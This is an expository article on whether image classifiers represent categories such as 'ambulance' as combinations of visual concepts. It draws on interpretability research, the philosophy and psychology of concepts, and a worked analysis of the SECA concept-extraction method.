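# Object categories as conjunctions of visual concepts, and whether image classifiers compute them

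## What is being claimed when a category is broken into concepts

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of a category, such as ambulance, lobster or moving van. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples, so no programmer writes down what makes something an ambulance. People who want to know what such a network has learned often try to describe it in terms of simpler things they can point to. In *What do You Mean?*, Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021) describe an ambulance as "a car-shaped object" with a red cross or a blue star on it. This description breaks the category into a shape, a colour and a symbol, joined by "and" and "or".

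Here, a concept is a property or part of an image that a person can name, such as red, striped, wheel or cross. Some researchers use the word more broadly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, allows for concepts that have no natural human description. But a person who proposes a decomposition can only include concepts they can name. A conjunction is a rule that holds only when every concept on its list is present. The ambulance description is two conjunctions, one with the cross and one with the star, joined by "or".

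### One description, three claims

Someone who offers this description could mean it as a definition of an ambulance. The definition is a claim about the category, and it would be true or false even if nobody had ever built a classifier.

They could also mean that a particular classifier outputs "ambulance" for exactly the pictures that fit the formula. A formula over concepts that reproduces a classifier's outputs is a decision rule, whatever happens inside the network. Or they could mean internal composition, in which the network represents the shape and the symbol somewhere between the pixels and the output, and uses those representations to arrive at the class.

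One of these claims can be true while another is false, though they are easy to confuse. Balayn and colleagues imagine an auditor who asks whether a model recognises ambulances by the cross and the flashing lights or by the blue sky behind them. If the model relies on the sky, the definition can still be correct, because what ambulances are does not depend on how a classifier recognises them. A classifier might also follow the rule "van with a cross" without exception, and the rule would still fail as a definition, since some ambulances have no cross and some charity vans with a cross carry only blankets.

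The difference between a decision rule and internal composition is harder to see. Two networks can give the same answer on every image but compute it differently. One has a part that responds to vans, a part that responds to crosses, and a later part that responds only when both do. The other stores many templates of whole ambulances from different angles, cross included, and answers "ambulance" when any template fits. "Van and cross" is an accurate decision rule for both networks, even though nothing in the second responds to a cross by itself.

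*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of two networks with the same outputs but different internal workings. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so its outputs for all positions make up one picture of a skull. One network came from Picbreeder, an experiment in open-ended evolutionary search. The researchers trained the other conventionally, adjusting its weights step by step to reduce error until it drew the same skull. Each internal unit's response can also be drawn as a picture, so they could compare the networks unit by unit. The evolved network came close to having a separate component for each feature of the image. In the trained network, several disconnected components did the same job, and each was mixed up with unrelated features. These are toy networks doing a much simpler task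 than classification, but a single image shows the whole behaviour of both, so no further test of outputs could have told them apart.

Internal composition roughly guarantees a decision rule, but the rule uses the network's version of the concepts. A unit that responds to crosses may also respond to a window frame with the same outline. The rule that fits the outputs is then "van and anything that activates this unit", which is not quite "van and cross".

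### The cross and the light

Suppose the training pictures show only vans. Every ambulance among them has both a cross and a flashing light, and no other van has either. Four rules fit these pictures perfectly:

| Rule | Cross and light (training ambulances) | Neither (other training vans) | Cross, no light | Light, no cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van and cross | yes | no | yes | no |
| van and light | yes | no | no | yes |
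| van and cross and light | yes | no | no | no |
| van and (cross or light) | yes | no | yes | yes |

Two concepts can occur in four combinations, and the training set contains two of them. A rule that fits the training set must classify those two correctly but can classify each of the other two either way, so 2 × 2 = 4 rules fit. If a third concept, an orange stripe, always appears with the cross and the light, there are eight combinations, six of them unseen, and 2⁶ = 64 rules fit.

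Neither another ten thousand pictures of the same kind nor a perfect score on held-out test pictures from the same source would shorten the list. Telling "van and cross" from "van and light" takes a van with only one of the two features. Deciding among all four rules takes both a van with a cross and no light and a van with a light and no cross.

Machine-learning researchers call the general problem underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) applies the term to any training procedure that could return many different predictors with about the same error on data like the training data. The usual test on held-out data supports claims about a predictor's average performance on similar data, but not about its behavior on other kinds of data.

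In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues ran a version of the cross-and-light case on real networks. The training pictures showed simple figures on a black background, in three classes. Colour, shape, size and orientation always went together, so any one of them alone gave the right label. The researchers then tested the networks on figures that broke this pattern. For example, if small figures had gone with class 1, triangles with class 2 and blue figures with class 3, a network's label for a small blue triangle shows which cue it uses. Across three network designs, with ten random starting points each, the networks overwhelmingly used colour. Scored as colour classifiers, they were nearly 100% accurate. For two of the designs, accuracy on the other cues was 33.3%, which is what a network using only colour must get with three classes. The third design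 also made some use of size, shape and orientation. When colour was no longer among the cues, the networks mostly used size.

Their experiment with photographs of faces raises a more serious problem for confirming a decomposition. The networks perfectly labelled pictures in which age, gender and ethnicity were matched, yet none of these three cues was enough to explain the result. Scimeca and colleagues suspect a further cue that nobody had labelled. The same could happen with ambulances. If a network labels both the van with only a cross and the van with only a light "ambulance", the table suggests "cross or light", but a network that relies on the paintwork would give the same answers.

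### From the picture to the class score

A network works in steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list, which is the layer's activation for a given image. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write this as a₀ = x, where x is the input, and aₗ = fₗ(aₗ₋₁) for each layer l up to the last. In an image classifier, x holds the pixel values, and the last layer outputs one number per class, called the class score or logit. A final step turns the scores into probabilities, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

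An activation of 500 numbers is a point in a 500-dimensional space. A direction in this space is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the products gives a sum that measures how far the activation lies along the direction. For example, the activation (2, 1, 4) and the weights (0, 1, 0.5) give 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If the sum is reliably higher for pictures with a cross than for pictures without one, the weights give a concept direction for "cross". Some concepts may not have such a direction. Barez and colleagues consider the idea that networks represent concepts as directions to be a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

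The usual way to find such a direction is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activation as input instead of the picture. A researcher collects pictures with and without crosses, runs them through the network, records the activations at some layer, and fits the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also works on new pictures, the concept is decodable at that layer. The simplest probes are linear. They compute a weighted sum like the one above and compare it with a threshold. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes and used them to show that the classes become easier to separate with each successive layer.

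Some classifiers have no fixed list of classes. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) presents CLIP, a vision-language model in which one network turns images into lists of numbers and another does the same for text. Training on 400 million captioned images makes the lists similar when an image and caption match and dissimilar when they don't. To classify a picture, CLIP compares the picture's list with the lists for the names or descriptions of the candidate classes and returns the class with the closest list.

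### What would count as evidence

People's judgements about cases are the evidence for or against the definition. If it is meant strictly, it is refuted by one clear case of an ambulance with neither a cross nor a star, or of a car-shaped thing that has one of them but isn't an ambulance. Many people mean something looser. Balayn and colleagues use typicality, the degree to which a property goes with a category, which psychologists measure by asking people to rate it on a scale. A cross can be highly typical of ambulances without being necessary or sufficient for being one.

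People can misjudge whether something belongs to a category because they miss a visual detail, so a wrong judgement may be little evidence about the category itself. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, note that there is no agreed standard for what concepts are, and they avoid the dispute by making up their categories. They drew 18 classes of figures with names like "dax" and "blick", each defined by a conjunction of a layout, a shape and a type of edge, so the definitions are true by stipulation. They showed 150 people three examples of each class and asked them to sort new ones. The majority answer matched the label 63% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. People often confused classes that differ only in whether the edge is clean or fuzzy, because the difference is hard to see.

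Testing a claim about a classifier's decision rule requires its outputs on chosen images. The ideal images are minimal pairs, which differ in only one concept. Lovering and Pavlick could produce these at will because a program drew their figures and could change only the shape while keeping the position and size of everything fixed.

Removing one feature from a photograph can change others. Painting over the cross on a van leaves a smooth patch, and removing the light changes the outline of the roof. Research on shape and texture shows how much this can matter. A standard test gives the shape of one object the surface of another and records which of the two the classifier names. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that the borrowed surfaces also bring colour and pieces of contour with them, and that they fill the background as well as the object. An apparent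 preference for texture in these pictures could therefore be a preference for the colour, the contours or the filled background.

*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the cue a network follows when two cues conflict from the cue it depends on for ordinary recognition. A network might follow texture in every conflict and still lose almost no accuracy when texture is removed, because shape is enough to recognize the object. Measuring dependence requires weakening each cue in turn and comparing the losses, and the comparison is fair only if both operations do equal damage. In earlier work, convolutional networks, a common design for image classifiers, lost more accuracy when shape was weakened than when texture was. Jiang and colleagues used blur to weaken texture and distortion to weaken shape,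 and measured the damage from each by how much harder it became to separate the categories using a fixed set of hand-designed image measurements. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blur, which suggests that they depend more on texture. Even a claim about outputs alone can therefore depend on how the experimenter removes a concept.

Showing that a network composes a category from concepts internally takes more evidence than its outputs or a probe can provide. Even if a probe detects crosses almost perfectly from a middle layer, the later layers may not use this information. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that nothing downstream uses. Joshi and colleagues explain the difference with a ladder of causal questions. A probe establishes an association between activations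 and crosses. Whether the network uses this information is a question about intervention, which can be answered only by changing the activation and observing the effect.

In the ambulance case, that means leaving the picture unchanged, removing the cross from the activation at some layer (an ablation), and running the remaining layers. If the ambulance score drops, that is evidence that the network uses the cross to classify those pictures as ambulances, but it doesn't establish this, because the edit may also have removed something else. If the score doesn't change, the network may have a second copy of the same information elsewhere.

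The pairing of the cross and the light is a problem here as well. Joshi and colleagues observe that testing whether two properties vary independently requires cases in which one changes and the other does not. A probe for crosses trained only on images where they appear with lights may have found a direction for lights, or for the pair. Ablating that direction could lower the ambulance score even in a network that doesn't use crosses. Work on activations therefore needs the van with a cross and no light as much as work on outputs does.

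Lovering and Pavlick tested for all of this on their 18 classes, using several image networks, each with a simple classifier on top. The definitions held by construction. The models did well on the minimal pairs, and probes could decode the component concepts from the activations. But the models failed the tests in which removing a concept should have spoiled the predictions that depend on it and no others. Lovering and Pavlick think that better tools for analysing internal states might close the gap between these failures and the other results, so the fault could lie with either the networks or the method of removal.

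## Writing the rule and checking that the category obeys it

Lovering and Pavlick's figures fit their definitions because the definitions came first. But ambulances already exist, so whoever writes a rule for them has to check it case by case.

Philosophers call the view that such a rule exists the classical theory of concepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* describes an analysis of a concept as a set of conditions that are individually necessary, so every member meets each one, and jointly sufficient, so anything that meets them all is a member. A classical definition is therefore a conjunction. The stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) is the bachelor, who is an unmarried man. Much of the theory's appeal is that a child could learn a category by combining the conditions, an adult could sort things by checking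 each one, and the same conditions would determine what the word refers to.

### Learning "red and triangle" from cards

Early cognitive psychologists studied categories that fit this theory exactly. They had people learn rules such as "large and red and round" (Goodman and Tenenbaum, 2008). Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin introduced the best-known task in *A Study of Thinking* (1956). *Selection Strategies in Cooperative Group Concept Attainment* (McGlynn, 1967) describes the procedure. The experimenter lays out cards that vary in shape, colour and other attributes, silently picks a combination such as "red triangle", and points to one card that fits. The participant then chooses further cards, is told after each whether it fits, and tries to work out the rule in as few choices as possible.

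Some participants tested whole hypotheses, which McGlynn calls scanning. Others used focusing, keeping the card they knew to be correct as a reference and choosing another that differed from it in a single value. If the red triangle fits and the blue triangle does not, the colour matters. This minimal-pair comparison works well for a conjunction.

Removing one feature at a time misleads when the rule contains "or". Suppose an ambulance is defined as a van with a red cross or a blue star. A van with both emblems is still an ambulance if either one is removed, so a tester who removes one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Snow (1968), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Thinking in Children*, gives the right method for such rules, which is to start from a card that does not fit and change one value at a time. For the ambulance, that means adding a cross to a plain van, then separately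 adding a star to a plain van.

Bruner and his colleagues found that adults are bad at learning rules that use "or". Snow reports that they keep relying on positive examples, even though this doesn't help with such rules. One common mistake is to look for what all the positive examples share and propose that as the rule. If ambulances are car-shaped and have either a cross or a star, this method gives only "car-shaped". Snow gave 97 children aged five to thirteen a simpler version of the task, with rules such as "red and square" and "red or square", and children of every age made more errors with "or".

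Feldman's *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000) offers an explanation based mostly on group size rather than on the words "and" and "or". Two concepts make four combinations, of which "and" picks out one and "or" picks out three, so swapping members and non-members turns one kind of problem into the other. Feldman found that people generally learn better when the smaller group is labelled as examples. Snow's decks complicate this a little because they contained equal numbers of positive and negative cards. But in the "or" decks the positive cards were of two kinds and the negative cards of one, so variety among the positives may make the task hard. Under either explanation, a person who writes a decomposition by looking through pictures of ambulances is likely to write a conjunction and miss an alternative.

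### What games have in common

Outside the laboratory, few definitions have succeeded, and none without controversy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For example, philosophers long defined knowledge as justified true belief. Edmund Gettier challenged that definition in 1963, and dozens of papers since then have not produced an agreed replacement.

Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that the things a word applies to can have a family resemblance without sharing a closed set of features, according to the summary in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998). Relatives resemble each other in this way when some share a nose and others a chin. Wittgenstein's example was games. Chess has a winner, but a child's game of bouncing a ball against a wall does not. Patience has one player, and roulette takes no skill.

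Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis (1975) made the idea measurable by asking people to list the attributes of things in everyday categories such as fruit and furniture, then counting how many attributes each item shared with others in its category. People rated the items that shared more attributes as more typical. People also categorize typical items faster, agreeing more quickly that an apple is a fruit than that a plum is.

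Typicality effects are weaker evidence against definitions than they may seem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the classical theory is consistent with these effects but doesn't explain them. People even rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, even though "odd" has an exact definition. The long failure to find definitions is stronger evidence against them, although they could exist and be hard to find.

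Prototype theory, the main alternative to come out of this work, requires a member to have enough of the category's properties, rather than all of them. It explains why typical members are easy to recognise and why an object missing a feature often still counts as a member. It explains considered judgements less well. If a surgeon alters a dog to look like a raccoon, most people, including children, think it is still a dog.

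### Pet fish

A typical pet is a cat or a dog, and a typical fish is something like a cod. A typical pet fish is a goldfish, which is a poor example of both. Its bright colour is typical of pet fish but is not part of the prototype of a pet or of a fish.

Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore thought that cases like this refute the theory. They argued that people can understand endless new combinations of concepts only because the meaning of a combination follows from the meanings of its parts. Prototypes do not combine in this way, so concepts cannot be prototypes. Others had accepted the objection but thought that the failures were confined to fairly exotic cases, such as those involving quantifiers or context. In *The red herring and the pet fish* (1996), Fodor and Lepore replied that prototypes fail to combine even in very simple examples. They considered it one of the most certain claims in cognitive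 science that concepts lack a statistical structure. Some combinations have no prototype at all. For example, people understand the phrase "a chair that someone purchased on a Wednesday" without having a picture of a typical one.

One possible solution is to give each concept a core in addition to its prototype. People would use the prototype for quick recognition and the core for combining concepts and judging carefully. But if the core is a definition, as some proposed, we still have the problem of finding definitions.

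Other prototype theorists proposed that people combine prototypes by pooling the typical properties of both concepts, dropping the ones that clash, and adding others from what they know about the world. For "pet bird", people drop "flies south in winter" and add "lives in a cage". These theorists also doubted that people use "and" in its logical sense. They had 36 people judge which of 43 leisure activities were sports and which were games, and four weeks later asked the same people about "sports which are games" or "games which are sports". This time, people accepted 54% of the activities they had earlier called sports but not games.

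Pooling predicts that mistake. Suppose that sports and games each have three typical properties, and that an activity needs two of the three to belong to either category. Four of the six should then be enough for "a sport which is a game". An activity with all three sport properties and one game property has four, so it counts as "a sport which is a game" even though it doesn't have enough game properties to count as a game.

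This does not meet Fodor and Lepore's requirement, because "lives in a cage" comes from knowing how people keep birds, not from the concepts of pet and bird. But it makes the requirement look less like a description of how people think. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that the dispute gradually gave way to the view that people use prototypes, remembered examples and theories.

Goldfish remain a practical problem for anyone who decomposes a visual category such as "pet fish". A detector for typical pets and a detector for typical fish can both give a goldfish a low score, and combining them with "and" can lower the score further.

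### Trying the ambulance rule on cases

The rule to test for ambulances is "car-shaped, with a red cross or a blue star". An ambulance marked only with the word "ambulance" and a pattern of coloured squares doesn't satisfy it. Adding "or the word 'ambulance'" covers that case, but an air ambulance is a helicopter, so "car-shaped" needs an alternative too.

A toy ambulance has the shape and the cross that the rule requires, but most people would say it isn't really an ambulance. A close-up photograph may give no clue to its size. If a classifier labels the photograph "ambulance", it agrees with the rule but is wrong about the object. The person who writes the rule has to decide before testing it whether the label refers to the actual vehicle or to the look of the picture, because that determines whether this result counts as an error.

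A baker's van with a red cross painted on it fits the rule but is still a baker's van, much as the altered dog is still a dog. And a plain van with a stretcher, oxygen and a crew could serve as an ambulance even though it has no red cross.

*A Study of Thinking* distinguishes functional categories from formal ones. Members of a functional category meet the requirements of some task, such as being large and strong enough to plug a hole in a dike. People construct a formal category by specifying which properties its members must have. "Ambulance" is mostly functional because it covers vehicles that people equip and use to carry patients, and they use the cross to show others this purpose. No list of visible features can define such a category, though a list may work very well as a rule for recognising its members in photographs of traffic.

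Road signs are much closer to formal categories. In many countries a stop sign is a red octagon with the word "STOP" on it because an authority specified the shape, colour and word. Laboratory classes such as Lovering and Pavlick's "dax" are also defined by specification. But the specification for a stop sign describes a new one, and a sign that has faded to pink is still a stop sign. Games, furniture, fruit and animal species have no such specification. Beak and plumage help people recognise a bird's species, but they do not make the bird a member of it.

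### Three forms of rule

The ambulance rule is more than a plain conjunction. Its two conjunctions joined by "or" put it in disjunctive normal form (DNF):

(car-shaped and red cross) or (car-shaped and blue star)

This rule is monotone, meaning it never uses "not", so adding a concept to a picture can never turn an ambulance into a non-ambulance.

Feldman points out that any yes-or-no rule over a fixed set of features can be written in DNF, by listing the combinations that count as members. With three features and four member combinations, the list has 3 × 4 = 12 terms, some of them with "not". Since every such rule has a DNF, the interesting question is how much the list can be shortened. For example, "red and square, or red and not square" is just "red". The six basic types of category with three features and four members have shortest formulas of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10 terms.

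Feldman taught people 41 types of category, using pictures of imaginary amoebas that differed in features such as the size and number of their nuclei. People made more mistakes when the shortest formula for the category was longer. Formula length, together with whether the members were the smaller or the larger group, explained about half of the variation in performance. For a decomposition, formula length shows how much the rule compresses the examples. If a DNF for ambulances needs another conjunction for every awkward photograph, it is turning into a list of the photographs.

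A weighted threshold instead gives each concept a weight, adds up the weights of the concepts present, and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold. Prototype theory's "enough of these properties" is a rule of this form. Suppose shape has weight 2, symbol 2 and colour 1.

| Threshold | Which pictures pass |
|---|---|
| 5 | those with shape, symbol and colour |
| 4 | those with shape and symbol, whatever the colour |
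| 3 | those with any two of the three |
| 2 | those with shape or symbol |
| 1 | those with any one of the three |

The weights are the same in every row. Someone who learns that shape and symbol matter twice as much as colour still does not know whether the rule is "all three", "any two" or "any one". At a threshold of 3, colour matters as much as shape, because any two features are enough to pass. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 with a threshold of 2 would give the same rule. So one cannot infer the rule from the importance weights alone, or the weights from the rule. One can identify the rule by testing pictures with some of the features missing. A picture with the right shape and colour but no symbol scores 3, so it passes in the third row and fails in the first two.

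Some rules have no weights at all. The ambulance rule is easy as long as "red cross" and "blue star" each count as one concept: give the shape 2, each emblem 1, and set the threshold at 3. But suppose the author splits the emblems into red, blue, cross and star, and wants a van with a red star or a blue cross to fail. Call t the total that the emblem must contribute once the shape is right. Then:

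red + cross ≥ t and blue + star ≥ t, so the four weights add up to at least 2t.

red + star < t and blue + cross < t, so the same four weights add up to less than 2t.

They cannot both be true, so no choice of weights will work. A DNF can express this case. Whether a category fits a weighted threshold therefore depends partly on what the author chooses to treat as a single concept.

### Choosing a combination by adding

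The table already contains a conjunction built only from addition and a threshold. A classifier that chooses among many classes may not need the threshold.

Lovering and Pavlick's 18 classes are all the combinations of three layouts, three shapes and two types of edge. Imagine that a network gives one score to each of these eight concepts, and that for some picture they come out as follows:

| Attribute | Scores |
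|---|---|
| Layout | horizontal 2.0, vertical 0.5, ring 0.1 |
| Shape | oval 1.4, polygon 0.9, rectangle 0.3 |
| Edge | fuzzy 0.8, clean 0.6 |

Let the score of a class be the sum of its three concept scores. The class of horizontal, fuzzy ovals gets 2.0 + 1.4 + 0.8 = 4.2. Every other class replaces at least one of these numbers with a lower one, so 4.2 is the highest total. If a, b and c are the scores for layout l, shape s and edge e, then

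max [a(l) + b(s) + c(e)] = max a(l) + max b(s) + max c(e),

where the maximum on the left runs over all 18 classes. The equation holds because every combination is a class, which lets each attribute reach its own maximum whatever the others do. The classifier picks out the right conjunction, and no unit in it stands for "and".

Lovering and Pavlick used linear classifiers to read both the classes and their component concepts from the networks' outputs. If linear scores rank the right value first for each attribute, then adding the scores of each class's attribute values gives a linear classifier that gets every class right. High accuracy on the 18 classes is therefore not evidence that anything in the network responds to a combination of concepts rather than to each concept separately.

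The method can fail if some of the classes are removed. Suppose the only classes are "red circle" and "blue square", and the picture shows a red square. Red scores 3 and blue 0, while square scores 1 and circle 0. "Red circle" gets 3 and "blue square" gets 1, so "red circle" wins because the colour score outweighs the shape score. If "red square" and "blue circle" were also classes, "red square" would win with 4, because the high score for red would help both red classes equally.

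Everyday categories are more like the set of two. Most classifiers have a class for ambulances but none for vans that are identical except for the missing cross. High scores for shape and paintwork can then make up for a missing cross, in which case a rule that looks like a conjunction on ordinary pictures turns out to be a weighted sum on unusual ones.

### Attribute tables and lists from language models

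Many decompositions start from an attribute table, with a row for each class and a column for each attribute. One much-used source is CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs in which annotators have marked attributes such as bill shape and wing colour. In *Neural Algebra of Classifiers*, Santa Cruz, Fernando and colleagues (2018) used it to build classifiers from formulas. Their opening example describes an albatross as "large wingspan and hooked beak" and a gull as "hooked beak and not large wingspan".

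These formulas distinguish albatrosses from gulls once we know the bird is one or the other, but they are poor definitions. An eagle also has a large wingspan and a hooked beak, and a parrot fits the formula for the gull. Often an attribute list only separates a class from its neighbours in the dataset, and a new neighbour can make it false. The "not" in the gull's formula, for example, is there only to exclude the albatross.

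Santa Cruz and colleagues object to applying such a formula by training a detector for each attribute and answering "albatross" when both respond, because this treats the attributes as independent and the detectors as perfect. If two detectors each find their attribute in 90% of the pictures that have it, and their misses are independent, both respond to only 81% of the birds that have both attributes. Attributes also look different on different objects, as age does on a bicycle and on a person.

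Their alternative was to learn the combination. Each attribute has a linear classifier, which is a list of weights on image features. A small network takes the lists for two attributes and returns a third, meant for pictures that show both. Flipping the signs of the weights gives "not", and "A or B" follows as "not (not A and not B)". They trained the network on about 3,000 pairs made from 250 bird attributes. On about 1,000 new pairs, the classifiers it produced were better than standard baselines at finding pictures with both attributes. This is good evidence that one can build a detector for a formula, but they did not test whether the formula picks out albatrosses.

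A table with one row per species also can't correctly describe a species whose sexes look different. The male red-winged blackbird, for example, is black with red shoulders, while the female is streaky brown. A row based on the majority of annotations describes whichever sex people photograph more often, and a row limited to what both sexes share omits these colours. The correct rule is a DNF with one conjunction for each sex, which a single row of an ordinary table can't express.

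Language models can now write the list instead. *Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for people who have only a vague idea of the category they want, such as "healthy food". A language model first splits the category into at most three unit concepts joined by "and" or "or". It then proposes narrower concepts to include, such as fresh fruit, or to exclude, such as fried fast food, and the user decides which concepts to keep after looking at example pictures. Next, the system searches for borderline pictures, such as a salad in a creamy sauce. The user labels them and explains any disagreement with the classifier, and the system revises the definition.

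In 18 sessions of an hour and a half each, classifiers built with these corrections had F1 scores 7.5% higher than those from automatic decomposition alone. F1 combines the share of accepted pictures that belong to the category with the share of the category's pictures that the classifier accepts. Wang and colleagues warn against asking a language model directly for borderline cases, because it may miss what a particular user cares about or describe pictures that do not exist. They instead had the model write search queries, grouped the real pictures that came back, and chose which groups to show partly by how useful the user's earlier feedback on them had been.

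In this system, the definition is also the prompt for the vision-language model that classifies each picture. The system picks the candidate revision that makes the model agree best with the user's labels so far. This favours wording that works well as a prompt, even if it doesn't describe the category accurately. The model also may not apply the text as written. If the definition is "a salad with a light dressing" and the model accepts the right salads, it may be detecting the dressing, or it may be accepting anything green in a bowl.

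## Finding rules by naming the regions a classifier responds to

One can start from a classifier's predictions and look for a rule that fits them, instead of writing a rule first and checking whether the classifier follows it. Balayn and colleagues built SECA (SEmantic Concept extraction and Analysis) to do this. They argued that existing methods did not easily handle questions about several concepts at once. With SECA, a user can ask whether a combination such as "cross and light and not sky" is associated with the prediction "ambulance".

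### From highlighted pixels to a table

SECA takes a sample of pictures and records the class that the network predicts for each. It then computes a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect the class score. The simplest kind of map uses the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Gradient maps are usually speckled, so Balayn and colleagues used SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of the picture:

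SmoothGrad(x) = (1/N) × [E(x + g₁) + … + E(x + g_N)]

Here E is the gradient map, each g is a fresh pattern of random noise, and N is the number of copies, which they set to ten.

Next, people draw boxes around whatever they recognise in the highlighted areas and name its type and attributes. For example, a blue cross on the side of a vehicle gets the type "cross" and the attribute "blue". Since people choose different words, SECA corrects the spelling and merges words that occur in similar contexts. This correctly merged "belly" and "stomach", but it also grouped the lobster's antenna with words for network equipment.

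The result is a table with a row for each picture and a column for each concept. A cell contains 1 if someone named the concept in a highlighted area of that picture. "Orange", "cross" and "orange cross" have separate columns, so an orange stripe beside a white cross gives a 1 in the first two but not the third. A 0 under "cross" can mean that the picture has no cross or that the map did not highlight it.

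A chi-square test then selects the concepts whose presence is significantly associated with the predicted class, and Cramér's V ranks them by the strength of that association. SECA adds a "not" column for each selected concept and an "and" column for each pair, then tests the new columns in the same way. Users can also enter their own formulas, including ones with "or".

### Cramér's V by hand

Suppose a network labels 100 pictures "ambulance" and 100 "van", and people then name a cross in 60 of the "ambulance" pictures and 5 of the "van" pictures.

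| Predicted class | Cross | No cross | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Van | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 65 | 135 | 200 |

For a table with two rows and two columns, V is the difference between the diagonal products, divided by the square root of the product of the four totals:

V = |60 × 95 − 40 × 5| / √(100 × 100 × 65 × 135) = 5500 / 9367 ≈ 0.59

V is 0 when the cross is equally common in both classes, and 1 when every picture in one class has it and no picture in the other does.

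Now suppose the cross is usually painted on a sliding door. The network doesn't use the door, but the highlighted area extends onto it, so people name a door in 60 ambulances and 5 vans. The door also scores 0.59, because V depends only on the counts. If the door and the cross appear in the same 65 pictures, "cross and door" and "cross or door" score 0.59 as well. V also doesn't show which class a concept is associated with, so a concept found in 5 ambulances and 60 vans would score 0.59, as would "not cross".

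SECA uses two other tools for longer rules. One is association-rule mining, which looks for combinations that often occur with a label and scores them by lift, the label's frequency among matching pictures divided by its frequency overall. In the example, 60 of the 65 pictures with a cross (92%) are predicted ambulances, compared with 50% of all pictures, so the lift is about 1.85.

The other tool is a decision tree, which splits the pictures by one concept after another. On a task with 78 concepts and 300 pictures, one branch classified pedestrians as male if the labels included none of "long", "ear", "background", "black" and "road". It was 96% accurate, but on only 25 pictures. About 676 million rules can be made by choosing five of the 78 concepts and requiring each to be present or absent, so some will fit 25 pictures well by luck. Balayn and colleagues acknowledge that the tree overfits,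 meaning it picks up chance patterns in the sample, and advise using only its first few levels when pictures are scarce.

This problem is less likely to affect single concepts, because the researchers ignored values of V below 0.2. For 300 pictures in two classes, a V of 0.2 corresponds to a chi-square value of 300 × 0.2² = 12, well above the 3.84 needed to pass the test. Chance alone would seldom produce a value that high, but an incidental concept like the door easily could.

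### Planted dates and cities

Nobody has a complete list of what an ordinary trained network uses, so Balayn and colleagues defend SECA with experiments in which they added a known cue to the images. They stamped text on pictures of pedestrians labelled male or female, so that the text indicated the label.

| What gave away the label | Some of the top concepts, with V |
|---|---|
| whether a time followed the date | hour, minute (0.93) |
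| white or yellow text | yellow year (0.96), yellow (0.94) |
| the combination of time and city name | not city and not minute (0.50), city and hour (0.45) |
| the combination of time and colour | yellow hour (0.60), white minute (0.53) |

The third experiment is the most relevant to decompositions. Women's pictures had either a date alone or a date with both a time and a city. Men's had a time without a city or a city without a time. Neither feature is any use by itself, and the rule for women is a DNF with "not" in it:

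(not city and not time) or (city and time)

SECA found these combinations, with scores that are close to the maximum even though they look weak. If the two kinds of women's picture are equally common, "not city and not time" fits 50 of 100 pictures of women and none of men, which gives V = 5000 / √(100 × 100 × 50 × 150) ≈ 0.58. Likewise, if half of all ambulances had a cross and half had a star, "cross" would score only 0.58 even for a network that followed the rule perfectly.

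The automatic search pairs only concepts that have passed the test individually, so it can miss some rules. In a perfectly even mixture, neither "city" nor "time" should pass. Someone who suspects a rule of this kind would do better to query it directly.

These experiments show that the labelling, merging and statistics can recover a known rule, but they are weaker evidence that SECA identifies what a network uses. The researchers took near-perfect accuracy on the training pictures as a sign that each network had learned the planted text, but they did not confirm it by moving the text to other pictures. Because the text was also associated with the labels in the pictures themselves, people who ignored the saliency maps and labelled everything they saw would probably have found the same top concepts. A harder test would be to plant a cue that the network does not use and check that SECA leaves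 it out. The closest result to this is "coat", which turned up in 13% of the women's pictures and 2% of the men's because it was always next to the text. It scored 0.19, just under the cut-off.

### Stripes, lights and crosses

Comparing different networks on pictures from the same collection is more informative. For the vehicle task, Balayn and colleagues used 3,000 pictures of ambulances and moving vans from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They compared a network trained on all of ImageNet with one they had fine-tuned (trained further) on these two classes alone. They annotated 300 pictures per task themselves to avoid confusion from inconsistent labelling.

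The table sets some of the concepts that separated predicted ambulances from predicted vans beside the parts of the verbal definition.

| Part of the definition | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| car-shaped | only in combinations, such as stripe and car side (0.46) | only in combinations, such as blue light and grey car side (0.45) |
| red cross | not reported | cross (0.39), light and cross (0.39) |
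| blue star | not reported | not reported |
| not in the definition | stripe (0.50), orange stripe (0.38) | light (0.61), blue light (0.53), road (0.32) |

Neither column looks much like the definition, but that doesn't refute the definition. The method finds features that separate ambulances from vans, while the definition also includes features they share. Both are car-shaped, for example, so a column for that shape would contain a 1 in almost every row and get a V near 0. The star may be missing only because few of the sampled ambulances had one.

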